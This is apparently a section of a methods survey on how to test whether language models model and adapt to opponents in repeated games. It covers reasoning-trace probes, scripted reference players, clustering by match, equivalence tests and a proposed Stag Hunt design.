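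### Estimates in written reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may form its estimate of the opponent only while it writes. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tracked this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B over 250 matches, 50 against each of five scripted opponents. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked which of the five strategies the opponent was using, or which action the model would take. They read the probabilities the model gave to the options instead of waiting for a written answer.

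| Opponent | Identified before reasoning | Identified after reasoning | Probability of best action, before | Probability of best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always-defect | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning clearly helped the model recognise always-cooperate, but much of its effect on the action did not depend on the opponent. Defection is the best action against the first three opponents and cooperation is best against tit-for-tat, so the table also gives the probability of defection against these four. Before reasoning, this probability was between 0.27 and 0.34 against all of them. Afterwards, it was 0.83 to 0.94 against the first three and 0.65 against tit-for-tat. The model ended up treating tit-for-tat differently,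 but the larger change was a general shift towards defection.

The model's estimate of its opponent usually settled well before its action did. In the median case, the estimate stopped changing 29 percent of the way through the reasoning against always-defect, 40 percent against always-cooperate, and 88 percent against tit-for-tat. The action settled only after about 98 percent of the reasoning. Changes in the estimate also predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse.

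We would expect this order if the estimate guides the action. But Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that the model typically reviews the log, discusses the opponent, and then calculates payoffs before deciding. A model that routinely followed this outline would produce the same order even if its discussion of the opponent had no effect on the action.

They also report that in 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended with the wrong strategy, it had the right one earlier. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model favoured the right answer about half the time before it began reasoning, and they checked its answer after every sentence. Counting how often each wrong answer appeared during the reasoning would show whether the model had recognised tit-for-tat.

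Some of the wrong answers may come from missing evidence rather than poor reasoning. The prompt showed only the latest ten rounds, and ten rounds of mutual defection could come from tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always-defect. A player that started with equal probabilities for these strategies should still give each one-third after seeing those rounds, so its guess would be right only a third of the time, however well it reasoned. Tirapongprasert and colleagues recognise that several opponents can look identical over the rounds shown. Comparing the model's probabilities with the Bayesian answer for the same ten rounds would help distinguish the two causes.

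The written text may also leave out things that affect the choice. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that translates the model's activations into the words they make more likely later in the text. In one match against tit-for-tat, words related to "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote any of them. Over all matches, words about punishment were most common against the random opponent, appearing in 74 percent of reasoning segments, compared with 70 percent for tit-for-tat and 56 percent for always-defect. Since the random opponent never punishes, these words don't reliably indicate that the model has recognised retaliation. They may reflect defections scattered among cooperative moves in the log.

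Removing sentences from the reasoning, such as the summary of the opponent's record in the round-14 example, gives more direct evidence that the reasoning matters. To find links between sentences, Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed one sentence at a time, left the later ones as written, and measured how much the model's predictions for the later words changed. Deleting a sentence affects its neighbours most, so they counted a link only if the effect was at least eight times the average for sentences the same distance apart.

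This is a reasonable control for distance, but it measures the effect on the text rather than on the final action. It can also miss an effect if a later sentence repeats the conclusion of the removed one. A stronger test would discard everything after the edited sentence and have the model write the rest many times.

The edit should also fit the log, or the model may correct it. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation would work well, because they are consistent with both always-cooperate and tit-for-tat. An experimenter could change only the sentence that identifies the opponent, from one of these strategies to the other. If the model then defected more often when the sentence named always-cooperate, and editing an unrelated sentence had no such effect, its written estimate would be influencing its choice.

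## Testing the measures on players whose rules are known

If a language model scores zero on a measure of adaptation, either the model didn't adapt or the measure can't detect adaptation. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026), a paper on automated scientific research, points out that an audit too insensitive to detect anything gives the same results as one that every candidate truly fails. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can first run programs with known rules, called reference players, through the same matches and analysis.

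### Four reference players

A useful set has four programs. One always makes the same move, one copies the opponent's last move, as tit-for-tat does, one picks whichever option the prompt lists first, and one estimates the opponent's type and plays the best reply to that type.

Some language models' choices do depend on the order in which the options are listed. Foster also had models play matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. As the matching player in the version with symmetric payoffs, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. Each option came first in half of the prompts, so the model chose each one 50 percent of the time overall, which looks like random play. In Bin Tareaf's SILICA experiments, swapping the order of the two actions in a Prisoner's Dilemma lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage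 points.

The table shows the results of three possible measures for the reference players in the original Stag Hunt example, where hare is worth 3 points. Each match lasts 20 rounds. A steady opponent hunts stag in 90 percent of rounds and a flighty one in 30 percent. Each prompt lists the options in random order.

| Player | Gain in points per round from first to second half, steady opponent | Extra stag choices against the steady opponent, rounds 11–20 | The same, counting only rounds after an opponent's stag |
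|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunts hare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies last move | about 0 | 60 percentage points | 0 |
| Picks first-listed option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Updating player | 0.16 | 99 percentage points | 99 percentage points |

The gain in points is a weak measure because the updating player usually settles on stag within the first five rounds. Luck also makes points vary so much that an experimenter would need roughly 70 matches to detect a gain of 0.16. The overall difference in stag choices is much larger, but the copier shows it too. Only the last measure separates the updating player from the other three, but a player following the seven-of-nine rule would score 95 on it without estimating anything.

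Reference players can also show the limits of a good score. Kingston and colleagues reversed the order of the listed actions in their card and board games and measured how often the choice changed. It changed in 21 percent of paired decisions for Qwen, 27 percent for OLMo and 19 percent for Mistral, compared with 100 percent for a program that follows list position. But a Bayesian player and a program that always names the same action would both get a perfect score of 0. Mistral had a perfect score in Leduc poker, where it chose the same action whatever its cards.

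### An adaptive agent that scored close to zero

Kingston and colleagues also checked their measure of learning across hands, which had given inconclusive results for every language model. They wrote a program that starts with the near-equilibrium strategy as its model of the opponent, counts what the opponent does in each publicly visible situation, and recalculates its best reply every 50 hands. It uses only information available to the models with memory, namely the public actions in finished hands and its own payoffs. The program played 2,000 hands against each of the four opponents in each of the five games, and repeated this ten times.

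The score is the average reward in the first thousand hands minus the average in the second thousand, so a player that improves gets a negative score. The adaptive program scored within 0.04 of zero in 18 of the 20 combinations of game and opponent. The table gives six of them.

| Game and opponent | Reward per hand, hands 1–100 | Reward per hand, hands 101–2,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, always bets | 0.14 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
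| Liar's Dice, always bets | 0.64 | 0.84 | −0.02 |
| Goofspiel, always bets | 2.12 | 2.50 | −0.04 |
| Dark Hex, always bets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Kuhn poker, near-equilibrium | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Leduc poker, near-equilibrium | −0.09 | −0.26 | 0.16 |

In the first three rows, the program clearly adapted, but it did so early in the first thousand hands. If its reward in Kuhn poker had jumped by 0.20 after exactly 100 hands, 900 of the first thousand hands would already have had the higher reward, and the averages of the two halves would have differed by only 0.02.

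Other opponents left the program little to exploit. In Leduc poker, it did worse against the near-equilibrium opponent as it gathered data. Its model of the opponent ignored the opponent's hidden card, and the best reply to that model was easy to exploit. An adaptive program is therefore a useful reference only if the experimenter has confirmed that it adapts well in the game being tested.

The measure also gives better scores to players that start badly. In Dark Hex, the adaptive program earned 1.00 a hand against the always-bet opponent from the start, so it had no room to improve and scored 0. Qwen with a running summary scored −0.84 in the same game against the same opponent, which would look like much stronger adaptation. A score near zero therefore can't show that a model failed to learn, because a program that did learn gets the same score.

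Kingston and colleagues suggest measuring changes within the first 100 hands and comparing the models with a hindsight player whose model of the opponent uses the hidden information. The experimenter should also choose opponents whose weaknesses are large enough to detect in the rewards.

The language model itself can serve as a reference player if the experimenter tells it the opponent's rule. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the exact rules their hide-and-seek opponents used to update their beliefs and choose actions. The action probabilities it calculated were within 0.001 of the true ones in 96.3 percent of 54 decisions, so it could do the calculation and use the answer format. Without the rules, its reports of what the opponent believed were less accurate than answering 50 percent every time, with a mean squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.013. When they gave it the opponent's true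 belief instead, it chose the best action in 96.3 percent of decisions, up from 66.7 percent. The tests used few matches, but they suggest that the model had more trouble inferring the belief from the history than using it.

### Scripted players in a public-goods game

Bin Tareaf included scripted players in SILICA's public-goods game, and the scripted players' results show that a familiar pattern of play need not reflect learning. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 points each and decide how much to put into a shared pool. Each contributed point returns 0.4 points to every player. People typically start by contributing about half their points and contribute less as the game goes on.

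A conditional cooperator, which bases its contribution on what the others gave, went from contributing 48 percent of its points to contributing 7 percent. A fixed rule can produce such a fall. If every player gave 81 percent of what the others had given in the previous round, contributions would decline by about that much over ten rounds. A Roth-Erev learner, which repeats actions more often when they have brought high payoffs, lowered its contribution by only 3 percentage points. SILICA's rule required a change of 10 points to count a decline.

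Only one of the 11 language models with complete data showed the decline. The other ten may still be able to learn, because a program that learns from its rewards didn't show it either. The model that did show it might have been following a rule like the conditional cooperator's. In SILICA's Prisoner's Dilemma, every language model fell outside the 20 to 50 percent range of cooperation reported for people, but the Roth-Erev learner fell within it, cooperating in 42 percent of rounds. A player can therefore match the human average without modelling its opponent.

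### The match as the unit of analysis

Rounds in the same match are not independent observations, because they share an opponent and a history, and one early defection can affect every later choice. Treating them as independent doesn't change the average, but it makes the margin of error too small. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns about the same mistake with repeated answers to one prompt, and notes that it is hard to spot because the estimate looks unchanged.

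*GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for the size of the problem, which it credits to the statistician Leslie Kish. If each match has m rounds and the correlation between choices in the same match is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent rounds by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1).

Suppose, using invented figures, that an experimenter runs 192 matches of 20 rounds, or 3,840 rounds in all, and that the correlation is 0.5. The factor is 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 10.5, so the 3,840 rounds carry about as much information as 366 independent ones. If the model cooperates half the time, the true margin of error is about 5 percentage points, whereas treating all the rounds as independent gives 1.6.

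In this illustration, doubling every match to 40 rounds would raise the equivalent number of independent rounds only from 366 to 375, while doubling the number of matches would raise it to 731. In real data, correlations usually weaken as rounds get further apart, so longer matches may help somewhat more, but adding matches is still generally the better use of a budget.

The simplest solution is to reduce each match to a single number, such as its cooperation rate, and analyse those numbers. *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* (2026) does this with about 88 market games, using one median for each, despite some loss of statistical power. Xie and colleagues instead resample whole matches to calculate confidence intervals, so that decisions from the same match stay together. When two language models play each other, both players' choices belong to the same unit,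 so Huynh and colleagues group their data by pair of players.

Sometimes the right unit is larger than a match. To show that a result holds across wordings or for language models in general, a study has to test many wordings or many models. Foster treated his 12 versions of each prompt as the units when estimating how models responded to payoffs. Twelve is rather few, because standard methods need about 50 groups to work well, according to *GYROval*. With 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5 percent false positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. Foster therefore used a resampling method suited to small numbers of groups.

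Repeating a match at temperature 0 adds very little information. If the opponent's rule also has no randomness, both players will make nearly the same moves each time, so 100 runs mostly check that the software is consistent. In the games of Kingston and colleagues, the ten repetitions at temperature 0 differed only in the deal, so their confidence intervals reflect variation in the cards dealt, not uncertainty about the model. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) handles this better by presenting 144 different games in four forms each and grouping the four forms of each game in the analysis instead of counting them as independent.

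At higher temperatures, repeated calls with the same prompt are independent draws, but they only show how the model responds to that prompt. An experimenter who sends one history 1,000 times measures the response to that history very precisely but learns little about responses to other histories.

### Claims that an edit had no effect

Many of the predictions in these experiments are that nothing will change. For example, shuffling the rounds should not affect a player that uses only the number of stags. A non-significant result does not confirm this prediction, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. But with a very large sample, even a trivial difference will be significant, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes for its more than 11,000 paired trials.

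An equivalence test deals with both problems. The experimenter first decides how large a difference would matter, say 5 percentage points. Two one-sided tests check whether the data rule out differences above +5 points and below −5 points. Passing both tests at the usual 5 percent level means that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. Bin Tareaf used this method to compare language models with people, and posted the limits publicly before the first run.

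Showing equivalence can take a lot of data. Suppose the 192 illustrative matches are split equally between original and shuffled histories. Even if the two observed cooperation rates were identical, the 90 percent interval would extend almost 9 percentage points either way, too wide to establish equivalence within 5 points. If there is truly no difference, the experimenter would need about 900 matches in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence. For a single pair of prepared histories, about 1,700 independent calls per history would be enough.

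*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of whether models give in to users who disagree with them, confirms one null result within its chosen limit of 4.5 percentage points. It describes another result, which had an uncertainty bound of 15.2 points, as unresolved. Choosing the limit after seeing the data supports a weaker claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) chose its limit this way and claims only that its data exclude effects above a certain size, not that the conditions are equivalent.

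### One experiment that combines the designs

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) combines several of these controls outside games. Two models read 50 short posts about office and remote work and then answered a question about remote work. Some conditions varied the mix of opinions, while another changed only the order of the same 50 posts. The models also answered the question without reading any posts. A similar design would work well for a repeated game.

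In a Stag Hunt where hare is worth 2 points instead of 3, stag is the better choice if the opponent will hunt stag with a probability above one half. The model sees a log of 12 finished rounds and makes one choice. Its past moves in every log are all hare, so its moves and earnings are the same in every condition and can't explain differences between conditions. They also don't reveal the opponent's moves, which the placebo has to keep hidden. The opponents ignore the model's moves, so the experimenter can prepare the logs in advance.

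The familiar opponents are the steady and flighty players. The steady log contains ten stags and two early hares, and the flighty log contains three early stags, eight hares and a final stag. In the reordered versions, one hare moves to the end. The placebo keeps the same layout but lists each of the opponent's moves as "not recorded".

The held-out opponents repeat a cycle of either two stags and a hare or three stags and a hare. Their logs (S for stag, H for hare) are:

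| Opponent | Twelve recorded moves | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Three-move cycle | H S S H S S H S S H S S | H |
| Four-move cycle | S H S S S H S S S H S S | S |

The last five moves are the same in both logs, so a rule that uses only those moves can't distinguish the opponents. The opponents hunted stag in 67 and 75 percent of rounds, so a player that relied on those frequencies would hunt stag against both.

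The plain version names the Stag Hunt and tells the story of the hunters. The disguised version keeps the payoffs but uses arbitrary labels and a different story, such as two firms choosing between a joint project and separate ones. The table gives the predicted choices, assuming the updating player's possible types include the two cycles where relevant.

| Condition | Constant play | Copies last move | Updating player |
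|---|---|---|---|
| True logs, steady / flighty | same action / same action | stag / stag | stag / hare |
| Reordered logs, steady / flighty | same action / same action | hare / hare | stag / hare |
| Placebo log | same action | its opening move | stag, its opening move |
| Held-out logs, three-move / four-move cycle | same action / same action | stag / stag | hare / stag |
| Disguised version of each log | one action throughout, perhaps a different one | a rule based on the last move, perhaps a different one | same as in the plain version |

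If the prompts list the options in random order, a player that chooses by list position will pick stag about half the time in every row. Before testing a language model, the experimenter should run all the reference players through the experiment and confirm that the analysis reproduces the table.

One log of each kind would demonstrate the method but wouldn't support a general claim. A full experiment would draw many steady and flighty logs, use cycles of several lengths, and treat each pair of logs as one unit. It would also add live matches against opponents that respond to the model, since prepared logs can't test whether a model explores or keeps a partner's cooperation.

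### Patterns that would remain ambiguous

A model might choose as the updating player does against the familiar opponents but hunt stag after both cyclic logs. This fits the fixed rule "hunt stag if most of the recorded moves were stag", but it also fits fictitious play and a Bayesian player that doesn't consider cyclic opponents. Changing the value of hare could distinguish the fixed rule from the other two, but those two might still be hard to tell apart.

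A player that hunts stag after both true logs could be copying the opponent's last move, or it could be updating its beliefs and allowing for the opponent to change. For example, an updating player that puts a 20 percent chance on a change of type after each round would hunt stag after the flighty log because that log ends in stag. The reordered steady log, which ends in hare, can separate the two players. The copier hunts hare, while the updating player hunts stag because it still expects stag slightly more than half the time. But the updating player's advantage from stag is less than a tenth of a point, so a real model might not choose consistently.

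A model could choose correctly after the cyclic logs by just continuing the opponent's list of moves, without considering the payoffs. This would work because the best reply to a predictable opponent in this game is to make the same move. To check for this, the experimenter could repeat the test with a game that rewards the opposite choice, such as hide-and-seek from the hider's side. The experimenter could also break the cycles while keeping the last five moves and the number of stags the same, which should make the difference between the two choices disappear.

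If the model hunts hare in every condition, it may be following a constant strategy cued by the prompt or continuing the run of 12 hare choices in its own record. Stating the opponent's rule in the prompt gives some indication of which explanation is right. If the model still hunts hare after reading that the opponent nearly always hunts stag, its choices in the other conditions can't show whether it learned from the log.

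The disguised version may also change how a sensible player acts, because a new story can alter what that player expects from its opponent at the start. This should matter little after the steady log, whose ten stags and two hares favour the steady type by about 1,200 to 1. Even a player that initially gave this type a one-in-a-thousand chance should then hunt stag. If a model hunts stag after this log in the plain version but hare in the disguised one, the story has probably cued a different strategy or made the log harder for the model to use, rather than changed its initial expectations.
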